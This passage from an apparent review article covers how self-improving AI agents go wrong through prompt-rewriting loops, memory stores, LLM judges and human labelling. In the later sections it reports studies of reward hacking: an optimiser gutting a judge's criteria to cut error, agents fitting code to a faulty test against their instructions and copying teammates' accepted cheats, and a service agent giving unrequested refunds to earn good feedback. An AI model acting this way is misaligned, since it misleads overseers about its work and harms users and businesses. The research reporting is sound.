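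Another remedy is to keep several versions of the harness instead of using one for every task. *HarnessX* tested this in a second GAIA experiment with GPT-5.4. When an edit helped some tasks and hurt others, the system created a new version, and it sent each task to the version with the best record on similar tasks. After 15 rounds this agent scored 87.4%, compared with 49.5% for the single harness. A simpler optimiser without the four stages scored 86.4%, so keeping separate versions seems to matter more than the stages. But the system had already seen these tasks, and it might send an unfamiliar one to the wrong version.

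### When a rewrite erases the instructions

The telecom agent accumulated too many rules, but a loop can also delete nearly all the instructions it has accumulated. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent working on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps such as email. At every step, a model rewrote the agent's accumulated instructions in full. By step 60 the text had grown to 18,282 tokens, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed it to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored without any accumulated instructions.

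The paper calls this context collapse. The numbers come from a single case study, but the same thing could happen in any loop where a model rewrites a long text in full.

The paper's remedy is to store the instructions as separate items, each with an identifier and counters for how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. A model proposes a few new or changed items, and ordinary code merges them into the list, so the model never rewrites the rest. A clean-up step removes near-duplicates. Agents using this method outperformed those using the comparison methods by 10.6% on average.

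However, itemised edits preserve bad rules as well as good ones. The telecom reminders were small additions, and removing near-duplicates would not necessarily catch two rules that contradict each other. A list of items is also not always the best format. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), the loop can also change how it builds its instructions, and it reached higher training accuracy than the itemised method with about a fifth as many trial runs.

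### Which traces the optimiser sees

An optimiser that sees only failures has no way of knowing what its edit might break. It also has limited space, so showing it more tasks means showing less of each. Nie and colleagues approximate the trade-off as

C ≈ A + B × (t + s × L),

where C is the total number of tokens the optimiser reads, A is the size of the agent's code, B is the number of tasks, t is the fixed cost of describing one task, s is the cost of one step of a trace, and L is the number of steps shown per task.

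In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the harness of a coding agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. With five tasks at a time, the agent scored 47% when Sonnet saw 10% of each trace, 80% when it saw half, and 40% when it saw everything. Each score comes from only 15 test tasks, so one task is worth almost 7 points and the exact figures mean little. But there was no sign that showing more of the trace is always better.

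The other experiments had equally mixed results. When a model wrote programs to play eight Atari games, it did better on four when it saw a long stretch of play before each revision, and on the other four when it saw a single move. In prompt tuning, scores on a film recommendation task were highest with one example at a time (89%, against 68% with three), while scores on a causal reasoning task were highest with five (53%, against 38% with one).

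The team also proposes a rule of thumb for setting L at about two-thirds of t ÷ s. When tuned on one set of coding tasks and applied to another, the rule came within 0.8 points of the best tested setting at all five budgets. With the two sets swapped, it was less reliable and missed the best setting by 18.5 points at one budget.

For the lamp shop, which parts of a trace are cut matters as much as how much is cut. A trace reduced to its last few messages would show a courteous refusal but not the date calculation that caused it.

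### Running the same loop again

A company normally runs its loop once, so it never sees how much the results could vary between runs. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two published methods three times each on three web-browsing benchmarks. In both methods, an agent writes lessons after each task and reads them during later ones. The agent ran on GPT-5-mini, whose weights stayed fixed, so only the text it read could accumulate changes.

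In 17 of 24 comparisons, scores varied more from run to run when the agent used lessons it had written than when it did not. On tasks in GitLab, a site for managing code, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 points to 7.8 under one of the methods. Early luck affects which lessons the agent writes, and those lessons affect the rest of the run.

Task order made an even bigger difference. On the WebArena benchmark, the better method raised the success rate by 1.5 points when tasks came in their usual order, a gain small enough to be due to chance. When the team shuffled the tasks, which is closer to how customer requests reach a shop, the same method lowered the success rate by 4.5 points. The usual order happens to begin with easy tasks, which gives the agent some successes to learn from before it reaches the hard ones.

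Many of the lessons were sensible but did not fit the agent's situation. The model that wrote them had no information that the agent could only use a browser, so it kept recommending APIs. On map tasks, the site sometimes failed to load, and the agent estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the surface of a sphere. Occasionally the estimate passed, and the agent saved the method as a lesson. The earlier in a run this happened, the more often the agent used the formula on later tasks.

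Ye and colleagues gave the lesson-writing model the benchmark's true results rather than a judge's opinion. Independent evidence that an answer is right therefore doesn't show that the method behind it is sound. Adding scoring criteria, error messages and a clearer description of the environment recovered 31% of the loss under shuffled orders, but the agent still did worse than with no lessons.

### When a judge decides what to keep

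Most office work, unlike a benchmark, has no built-in way to check answers, so operators use LLM judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on months of running prompt-rewriting loops for contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality.

One loop was supposed to tune an AI judge's prompt until its code ratings matched those of human experts. The optimiser replaced all the scoring criteria with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the software silently recorded each missing rating as 3 out of 5. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's own scores had been. The loop's acceptance check then promoted the new prompt, and only a human audit caught the problem.

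In the compliance work, a data-import bug had marked an agreement as compliant even though it lacked the required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the faulty label made this count as a mistake, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. Another optimiser had the agent open every explanation with terms that the judge favoured. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

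Wahi rewrote the code-quality judge's criteria four times to try to fix it, but its exact agreement with the reference ratings never rose above the original 46.3%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%. Even that figure is hard to interpret, because a model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference ratings.

In Wahi's current design, fixed checks can overrule a judge's advice, and a change stays only if the test pass rate does not fall. Over about fifty rounds, these checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. The judge had approved six of those, which then made the agent worse, in one case cutting a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The design still compares each version only with the one before, and most of its test suites have fewer than 20 cases, so it could miss a slow decline like the telecom agent's.

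*Local-First RSI* (2026) compared a judge with a fixed measurement on a mix of real improvements and decoys written to appeal to a judge. The judge, a 32-billion-parameter model running locally, kept 8 of 11 decoys and did not select the real improvement in any of the three runs. The fixed measurement kept no decoys. A larger judge might have done better.

But stronger models can also misjudge their own work. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) withheld a coding benchmark's tests from models and let them revise their harnesses using only their self-assessments. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.5 points. Across three models, the revised harnesses averaged 67.4%, compared with 72.3% when the models kept the original harness, generated five answers and picked one.

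*The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no automatic gate can accept every improvement and reject all other changes for all possible programs. The proof uses programs constructed to defeat the gate, so it doesn't rule out a very good test for refund conversations.

### Reading and undoing a prompt

People often consider prompt changes safe because anyone can read them and restore the old text, and some evidence supports this. A human auditor found Wahi's gutted prompt. *HarnessX* stores a manifest and an earlier version for every edit, and the telecom agent recovered within two rounds.

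But reading a prompt is a poor way to predict what an agent will do with it. Model reviewers read and approved the sixth telecom reminder and the six changes that Wahi's checks later reversed. A person might have judged them better, but the instructions that collapsed in Zhang and colleagues' example ran to roughly 14,000 words, and few engineers would reread that much after every edit. Even a careful reader could find each telecom reminder reasonable on its own, because the harm came from how they combined.

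Undoing a change requires someone to notice the problem and know which change to undo. Removing the sixth reminder would have returned the telecom agent to about 94.7%, not to the 100% it had reached in round 4. The cause may also be outside the prompt. In *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), changing the tools, skills and other agents available to an agent reduced its existing abilities by up to 34.7%. Restoring an old prompt may not restore the old behaviour if those tools, skills or other agents have changed.

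A rollback also doesn't help the customers the agent has already turned away, or remove the traces of those conversations. If the lamp shop later uses those traces as memories or training examples, the agent can repeat the mistake even after the prompt that caused it is gone.

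## Agents that learn from a memory of past tasks

When an agent retrieves past tasks from its memory as examples, it tends to copy them, including the ones that went wrong. An old mistake can therefore spread to new tasks even if nobody retrains the agent or edits its prompt.

### How a stored mistake spreads

Suppose the lamp shop adds such a memory to its agent.

1. When the lamp conversation ends, the software saves the customer's request together with what the agent did, which was to count 35 days from the order date and refuse.
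2. It converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places requests with similar meanings close together.
3. Weeks later, a customer wants to return a faulty toaster that also arrived late. The software compares the new request's embedding with the stored ones and picks the closest few.
4. It adds those old requests and responses to the model's input. The model now has a worked example that counts from the order date, and it counts the same way.
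5. The software saves the toaster refusal too, so the next customer with a late parcel may face two examples of the mistake.

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) use the term "experience-following" for the model's tendency to copy from memory. The more closely a stored request resembles the current one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. As the memory grows, it more often contains a close match, so the effect gets stronger. Copying helps if the stored output is correct.

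### Four rules for what to store

Xiong and colleagues tested three agents, mostly running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, and it retrieves four past tasks for each new question. Another plans a car's path over the next few seconds and retrieves one past case. The third uses network data to identify attacks on internet-connected devices and retrieves three past cases. Each agent started with 100 or 180 records in memory and worked through between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks under four rules for adding new ones.

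| Rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Store everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Store what a model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Store what matches the true answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

*Percentage of tasks solved. The last rule simulates a careful human reviewer.*

Storing everything was the worst choice for all three agents, though the difference on network attacks was tiny. For the driving agent, even the model judge's filter did worse than adding nothing. Memory size doesn't explain this, because the memory ended up with 1,161 records under the judge and 1,178 under the true-answer rule. The judge admitted about 980 new records while the agent succeeded on only about 740 tasks, so at least 240 of those records were failures. The judge's instructions only required a path to head roughly towards the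 goal, stay on drivable ground and avoid collisions, so a path could pass while straying far from the correct one.

For the health-records agent, the "judge" was only the agent's own signal that it considered the task finished. By the same calculation, more than half of the records this judge admitted were wrong, yet the agent was nearly twice as accurate as with the fixed memory. The signal did exclude runs that the agent considered unfinished, and the admission-rate formula implies that a crude filter can help if it rejects a larger share of wrong records than of correct ones.

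To check that bad records were causing the damage, the team reran the driving agent with the same retrieved cases but replaced the stored paths with the correct ones. Performance improved immediately. When the agent stored everything or relied on the judge, the performance gap between the real and corrected memories widened during the run. Under the true-answer rule, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent's own successful paths were slightly more useful as examples than the correct ones.

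### Deleting records

Xiong and colleagues also tested two rules for deleting records. The first removes records the agent rarely uses. For example, every 200 tasks, the health-records agent dropped any record it had not retrieved since the last check. The second removes records that lead to poor work. Once the agent has retrieved a record about five times, the software averages the agent's scores on the tasks where it used the record as an example, and deletes the record if the average is too low. This rule can also remove correct records that mislead the agent because they come from tasks that look similar to new ones but need different handling.

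When the scores came from true answers, deleting unhelpful records raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. Applying both rules gave 42.9% accuracy on health records with 248 records in memory instead of 1,012. When the scores came from a model judge, deleting records scored as unhelpful cut accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. An unreliable judge can harm a memory by admitting bad records and by deleting good ones.

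Neither rule would reliably remove the lamp refusal. If the judge counts a polite refusal as a success, every repetition of the mistake improves the record's average. The rule against rarely used records could even delete a corrected version of the case if none of the last 200 tasks involved a late parcel.

An agent that learns from customer ratings instead of correct answers can learn to earn good ratings at the business's expense. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a service agent whose memory links refunds with good feedback, so it begins to offer refunds that nobody requested. The researchers wrote 40 test cases from sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they had received. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had earned good feedback before, at the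 expense of the user or the business.

### How a deleted lesson comes back

Many memory systems also have a model read the traces and write general lessons, which are shorter and easier to apply to new cases. A model might conclude from the lamp and toaster refusals that the shop refuses refunds more than 30 days after the order.

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how such a lesson can return after an operator deletes it, which they call error reproduction. While the lesson is in use, the agent refuses more refunds, and those refusals enter the trace store. The next time a model looks for lessons, it finds a consistent pattern of refusals and writes the same rule again, even if it never sees the original. To prevent this, the operator also has to deal with the traces that the lesson influenced and any other lessons drawn from them. That requires a log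 of which lessons were in the agent's input during each run.

The paper's remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps traces and their outcomes but never stores lessons. For each new task, the software chooses one of four ways to use similar past tasks. It can show the agent the traces unchanged, or have a model turn them into useful action patterns, an overall strategy, or a list of mistakes to avoid. The software discards this guidance after the task.

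To choose among the four options, the software usually looks up as many as ten similar past attempts and gives each option the score

score = r + 0.5 × √(ln N ÷ n),

where r is the option's average reward in those attempts, N is the number of attempts found, and n is the number that used the option. A success earns 1 and a failure 0, minus 0.05 if the option needed an extra model call. Closer and more recent attempts count for more in the average. The second term is a bonus for options with little testing. If the software finds ten attempts, an option that was used in two of them gets a bonus of 0.54, while one that was used in four gets 0.38.

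### Ten rounds with and without stored lessons

Wang and colleagues compared memory designs on simulated household tasks, online shopping and elementary science experiments, using three models. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then tested it on separate tasks with its memory frozen.

| Model | No memory | Traces | Lessons | Traces and lessons | Anti-Persistence |
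|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 24.0 | 35.6 | 33.0 | 25.3 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 44.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 55.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53.4 | 65.2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 68.2 |

*Percentage of test tasks solved after ten rounds, averaged over the three benchmarks.*

Anti-Persistence had the best score in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The two exceptions were both with Gemma. On household tasks, Reflexion, an older method in which an agent writes notes about its attempts, scored 98.0% to Anti-Persistence's 97.3%. On science tasks, the memory with both traces and lessons scored 56.3% to Anti-Persistence's 54.1%. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between runs.

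The effect of storing lessons depended heavily on the model. Adding them to a trace memory lowered Llama's score by about ten points, to barely above its score with no memory, while Gemma's score rose slightly. Gemma was also the strongest of the three models without memory, so misleading lessons may harm better models less, although three models are too few to establish this.

Storing Anti-Persistence's guidance for later tasks, instead of discarding it, lowered the score in all four settings tested. Llama's success rate on household tasks fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, and Qwen's fell from 96.0% to 92.7%.

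These comparisons favour discarding lessons, but they don't show that error reproduction is the reason. The paper's evidence for that is an audit of lessons and their descendants, which are lessons drawn from traces the agent produced with the earlier lessons in its input. The audit flagged a lesson if the agent's success rate was at least 5 points lower on test tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on the others. In most of the six settings, descendants of flagged lessons were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. Task difficulty could also explain this association, since the agent may retrieve certain lessons mainly on hard tasks, and their descendants may cover the same hard tasks.

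In one controlled study, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of lessons with the same purpose, one correct and one wrong. On 30 tasks in simulated apps, an agent solved 23% without lessons, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the wrong ones. The content of a lesson therefore directly affects the agent's work, though the wrong lessons lowered the result by only about one task. In another controlled study, GPT-5.5 vetted lessons for the shopping agent before they entered its memory. Vetting raised the success rate of a lessons-only memory from 38.7% to 46.0%, but permanently adding the vetted lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its score from 56.0% to 44.0%. Neither study tested whether a wrong lesson leads to new traces from which a model draws the same lesson again.

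Anti-Persistence doesn't fully prevent that cycle either. If temporary guidance leads the lamp shop's agent to refuse a valid refund, the refusal stays in the trace store after the guidance is gone.

### Bad lessons from good traces

A model can write a bad lesson even when every trace is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve without memory. It received the solutions one at a time and revised its written lessons after each. After ten passes through the puzzles, the model solved about 53% of them using those lessons. When it wrote lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

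On a larger set of puzzles, accuracy depended on how the model could update its memory. It was 43.2% when the model rewrote old lessons, 50.0% when it could only add new ones, and 70.0% when it also could not see the old lessons while writing. Keeping the raw traces with no lessons gave 76.6%. So rewriting lessons and building on earlier ones both lowered accuracy, and the model lost some useful information the first time it summarised a trace.

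Performance also declined in stronger models, but later or less sharply. With full control over its own memory, GPT-5.5 rose from 78% to a peak of 80% and then fell to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, which was still better than having no memory.

But traces are long, and a busy support agent would soon have far more of them than a model can read. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the lessons but link each one to the trace behind it. Their agent starts with the lessons and can open the original trace when a lesson is vague, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed task.

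The team first examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A model judge attributed 52% of them to a memory item that the agent had followed. Some of these items were wrong, while others were valid but did not apply to the task, or the agent misused them. The remaining failures had no clear link to memory, and some may have been due to chance.

Across eight test sets, the agent scored 90.2% with lessons linked to traces, 87.0% with the same lessons but no traces, and 79.5% with no memory. The benefit was much less clear on a benchmark of retail customer service conversations, where the agent scored 88.2% with linked memory and 86.8% without memory, a gap well within the variation between runs. Three older memory methods scored slightly below the agent with no memory.

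Opening the trace helps when a lesson misdescribes what happened, but it helps less when the trace itself contains a mistake that the system recorded as a success. If the lamp shop's agent checks its rule against the lamp conversation, it will find a refusal that follows the rule. It would need the refund policy to discover that the rule is wrong. *MemDoctor* (2026) measured how much other evidence can matter by inserting false details into an agent's memory. This raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 percentage points when other records or images did.

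### When one agent copies another's cheat

Agents that share a memory can also learn from each other's mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this with programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. An agent could pass that test only by writing code to fit the wrong answer, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

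When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, labeled by whether the system had accepted it. When that record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a filter that looks for duplicate text could miss this kind of imitation.

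Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line stated that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw the cheats in the record still cheated.

Agents seem to treat the label partly as permission to cheat. They often cited it in their written reasoning. Merely telling lone agents that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat. But agents can also learn from the record how to pass a test that they cannot pass honestly, which would explain why rejected cheats still spread.

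Warnings worked much better before the system accepted a cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted.

Vaid also placed 256 agents in networks where each could see the work of six neighbours, without acceptance labels. One agent in each network cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share stayed at 12%.

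Most of these experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, but the effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also found that cheating spread through a shared memory of past submissions at rates that depended on the model, and that code review reduced cheating in a related set-up.

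It is less clear how long the habit lasts. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. In the networks, none of the agents cheated on a second problem. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would have a lasting effect if it entered a permanent memory or training data.

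For systems with shared records, Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and giving honest agents a way to warn others before work is accepted and to reverse the acceptance afterwards. At the lamp shop, this would mean marking a refusal as "resolved" in a shared memory only after someone or something has checked it against the refund policy and the delivery date.

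Removing rejected work from the agents' view might prevent more copying, but Vaid did not test this, and failed attempts can be useful. One of the four options in Anti-Persistence turns them into a list of mistakes to avoid. A shop could store its wrongful refusals separately and show the agent only the warning drawn from them. The agent would then learn to check the delivery date without seeing another refusal it might copy.

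## Workplace and support assistants corrected by human labels

Someone has to notice that a refusal was wrong before the lamp shop can store it as a warning. Several companies rely on customers, employees or auditors to notice such errors, but the labels these people provide also have gaps.

### NVIDIA's 495 complaints

NVIDIA's internal assistant, NVInfo, serves more than 30,000 employees. A router model sends each question to one of seven specialised components, such as those for holidays, company policies or the café menu. Another model rewrites the question into search terms, and the system retrieves documents and writes an answer. Over three months, users gave 729 thumbs up and 495 thumbs down. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* reports about 2,000 questions a week before the project, so if that volume held, users rated roughly one answer in twenty.

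A thumbs down does not show which step failed, so the team traced complaints back through the logs. For example, the router had sent "How many vacation days does NVIDIA Canada have?" to the holiday component instead of the policy one. When an employee in the Netherlands asked about pay day, the rewriting model searched for pay dates in the United States. The paper attributes 5.25% of the complaints to routing and about 3.2% to rewriting. The team then repaired only these two steps, which together accounted for fewer than one in ten complaints.

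The team used a model judge to find the routing errors. It flagged 140 cases, of which only 32 were real errors. The 5.25% corresponds to 26 errors, a difference the paper does not explain. Checking the flagged cases removes false alarms but cannot reveal errors the judge missed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on data labelled by AI, therefore recommends also reading a random sample of the unflagged records.

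### What the smaller router learned

The team added the 32 corrections to 729 existing examples, removed duplicates, and used 60% of the remaining 685 for training and the rest for testing. Since 729 is also the number of thumbs-up ratings, the existing examples were probably answers that users liked, with the old router's choice taken as correct.

The old router was Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters. A version with 8 billion parameters chose the right component 14% of the time before fine-tuning and 96% afterwards, matching the old router's accuracy. It took 0.08 seconds per question instead of 0.26. Employees would hardly notice the difference, because a full answer took about 12 seconds, but the smaller model is cheaper to run.

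These scores don't show whether the new router stopped making the old one's mistakes. If the labels for the 729 examples came from the old router's choices, the old router would get all of those right and all 32 corrections wrong, scoring 95.8% (729 of 761). A new router that copied every choice, including the mistakes, would score the same. The new router does send the Canadian vacation question to the right component, but the paper doesn't report accuracy on the corrections alone.

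For the rewriting step, engineers read 250 complaints, found ten bad rewrites and picked four as examples. A much larger model then generated 5,000 artificial examples from those four. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 77.5%, compared with 73.8% for the old 70-billion-parameter model. But the test questions came from the same artificial set, so the gain may not carry over to real questions.

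### Users who say nothing

Most users never rate an answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant at Google whose users rated only 0.6% of turns. Having a model assess the tone of each developer's next message gave a signal for about 8% of turns, most of it negative. But tone only shows whether a user is satisfied, and a developer can be satisfied with a subtly wrong answer. The model might also mistake a customer's polite "ok, thanks anyway" for praise.

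Complaints are still worth collecting because they can contain information that a model lacks. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise answers from real conversations with and without the user's complaint. The complaint raised a large model's success rate from 70% to 89% and a small model's from 26% to 53%. A model's scores determined these rates, and they matched human ratings only weakly on these conversations. They matched much better in a test with deliberately inserted errors, where complaints also helped.

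In cases where only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, a judge comparing the large model's two revisions preferred the fixed one just 34% of the time. A flywheel that uses such a judge to choose its training examples could discard many of the users' corrections.

### Labels from support staff

Support staff usually know the company's policies better than customers do. In the Airbnb pilot described in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, 40 support workers handled more than 5,000 cases with a system that drafted two replies for them to compare. They recorded four judgements as they worked:

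1. which draft was better, and by how much
2. whether they used it, and why
3. whether the documents behind the drafts were relevant
4. what information was missing

Each judgement typically took one to two minutes. Human and model reviewers then looked for contradictions, such as cases where a worker preferred one draft but sent the other. The preferences trained the model that writes replies, and the judgements about documents trained the models that find and rank them. Updating the models took weeks, down from three months when people labelled old conversations in spreadsheets and a separate labelling tool.

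| Measure | Old system | Trained on offline labels | Trained on labels from live work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents among the first 75 results | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top eight documents that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with sources chosen by people | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

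Staff also adopted the new system's drafts 4.5% more often. Offline labels would also have produced much of the improvement over the old system, so labelling during live work added less than the total gain. The test cases came from the live pilot, which may favour models trained on the pilot's labels.

It was useful to check staff's stated preferences against the drafts they adopted. Training on clear preferences alone raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the overlap with human-chosen sources from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team kept only the preferred drafts that staff had also adopted, helpfulness was 0.718 and the overlap was 0.137.

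Timing mattered for only one of the four judgements, the notes on missing information. Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the notes staff made during a case, but only 63.9% of those made afterwards. Staff could tire of labelling, according to the paper, and a short pilot would not reveal this.

### Auditors who review every case

*Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which people check every case. A Chinese parcel carrier uses it for appeals about who is liable for damaged parcels. The system recommends approving or rejecting each appeal, and a human auditor decides. Auditors already did this work, so their decisions provide labels without extra effort. When at least five errors share a cause, the loop changes one or two rules and tests the new version on past cases.

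The rules began as a language model's summary of how experts worked, but the deployed version is ordinary code that makes no model calls. During development, one rule rejected appeals that carried a shared-liability code. But the software displayed the current code, which the auditor might have assigned minutes earlier in the same review. Accuracy fell from 90% in the previous round to 70% on that round's small test set. It recovered once the rule used the auditor's written comments instead.

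On 1,462 cases set aside just before a 22-day deployment, the final system agreed with the auditors 77.3% of the time. Approving every appeal would have agreed with them 76.6% of the time. The system identified only 29% of the appeals that auditors rejected.

### Auditors who defer to the system

The auditors see the system's recommendation before they decide, so their labels are not fully independent evidence. Zha and colleagues call this the most important caveat for using such labels to evaluate a system.

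Seeing a model's suggestions can strongly influence human labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 online workers to label themes in recorded conversations. The majority labels matched 40% of GPT-4's suggestions when the workers had not seen the suggestions, and 81–87% when they had. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1 when measured against labels made without its suggestions, and 0.79 against labels made with them.

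Those workers were not specialists, and the themes were open to interpretation, but experts also defer to AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which very experienced radiologists read 82.3% of mammograms correctly, but only 45.5% when the AI suggestion was wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found a milder effect. AI help improved performance overall, but about 7% of the time people clearly adopted an AI error they would probably not have made alone.

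The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work. If reviewers can approve an output with one click but must fill in a long form to correct it, they will probably approve too many.

When auditors defer to an agent, its measured accuracy is higher than its true accuracy. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, and auditors accept all its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Its measured accuracy is 70% + 30% × 30% = 79%. If the auditors start accepting half of the wrong answers, measured accuracy rises to 85% with no change in the agent. In a loop like the parcel carrier's, the accepted errors also never count towards the five errors that trigger a rule change.

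### When confident cases skip review

As accuracy improves, Zha and colleagues plan to let high-confidence cases gradually bypass human review. That would create a selective labels problem, because only the reviewed cases would get human labels. If the system were confidently wrong about one kind of appeal, the error count would never reach five and the faulty rule would stay in use.

In the paper's test of 139 cases, the system reported high confidence in 72 of its 103 correct decisions and 23 of its 36 wrong ones. On these cases, exempting high-confidence decisions from review would avoid 95 reviews but leave 23 errors unreviewed. About 24% of the exempt decisions would be wrong, only slightly below the 30% among the rest.

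These cases were not typical of the carrier's daily traffic, where confidence might work better. The plan also defines high confidence as agreement between the system and the auditors, rather than as the system's own score. But agreement rises when auditors defer to the system, so cases could qualify for exemption because auditors had stopped questioning them.

### Keeping labels with a random audit

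The remedy is much the same as for refused refunds. A person checks a random sample of the exempt cases, regardless of how confident the agent was.

Suppose the lamp shop's agent decides 1,000 refund requests a week, and 800 of them are exempt from review. Staff check the other 200 and find 30 errors. They also audit a random 40 (5%) of the exempt cases and find two errors. Each audited case represents 20 exempt ones, so the estimate is 40 errors among the exempt cases and 70 overall, or 7%. Pooling all the checked cases would give 32 ÷ 240, or 13%, and would hide that more than half of the estimated errors are in cases staff normally never see.

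Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, prove that simple averages of audited cases can stay biased even with unlimited audits if the audits focus on cases that look uncertain. Their remedy is to weight each result by that case's own audit probability, so an operator can audit suspicious cases more often without excluding the rest. The method also uses a model judge's score for every case:

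estimated quality = average judge score + average of [(human score − judge score) ÷ audit probability],

where unaudited cases count as zero in the second average. The judge supplies a cheap first estimate, and the audits correct its bias. In a test on support tickets, the method chose the best model in all 40 trials and cut the cost of human audits by 90%.

*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system that screens content for low quality. A model passes some borderline items automatically and sends the rest to human reviewers. It passed 42% of borderline items, up from 20% under the previous system, while the estimated share of bad items it missed fell slightly. Pinterest could make that estimate only because it audited a random sample of the passed items.

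Small audits take a long time to produce a clear result. In the lamp shop's example, two errors in 40 cases could mean anywhere from about 5 to 135 errors among the 800 cases. After ten weeks at the same rate, the range would narrow to about 25 to 61 errors a week. In a similar example from *Who Is the Regression About?*, a 400-record pilot with only four missed cases was too small to support a conclusion.

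Waiting for five similar errors also takes much longer. If eight exempt cases a week contain the lamp agent's date mistake, a 5% audit finds one about every two and a half weeks, so finding five takes about three months. The shop could instead investigate after a single audited error, since each one represents about 20 cases.

The audit also has to be blind, or auditors may defer to the agent in these cases too. An auditor should decide from the customer's request, the order record and the refund policy before seeing the agent's answer. Zha and colleagues propose a blind study of this kind for their own system. To measure how much auditors defer, the shop could also show them the agent's answer before they decide in a random half of the audits, and compare how often they agree with it in each half.

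## A food-delivery agent retrained on its own failures

Human auditors cannot read every conversation of a busy support agent, so Keeta has a language model inspect conversations around the clock. Keeta hides earlier verdicts from the model so that they don't bias it. The agent then trains on the mistakes the model confirms. Jiang and colleagues call this system CARE. Training changes the agent's weights, where nobody can find and delete a bad lesson, so most of CARE's steps serve to keep bad lessons out of the training data.

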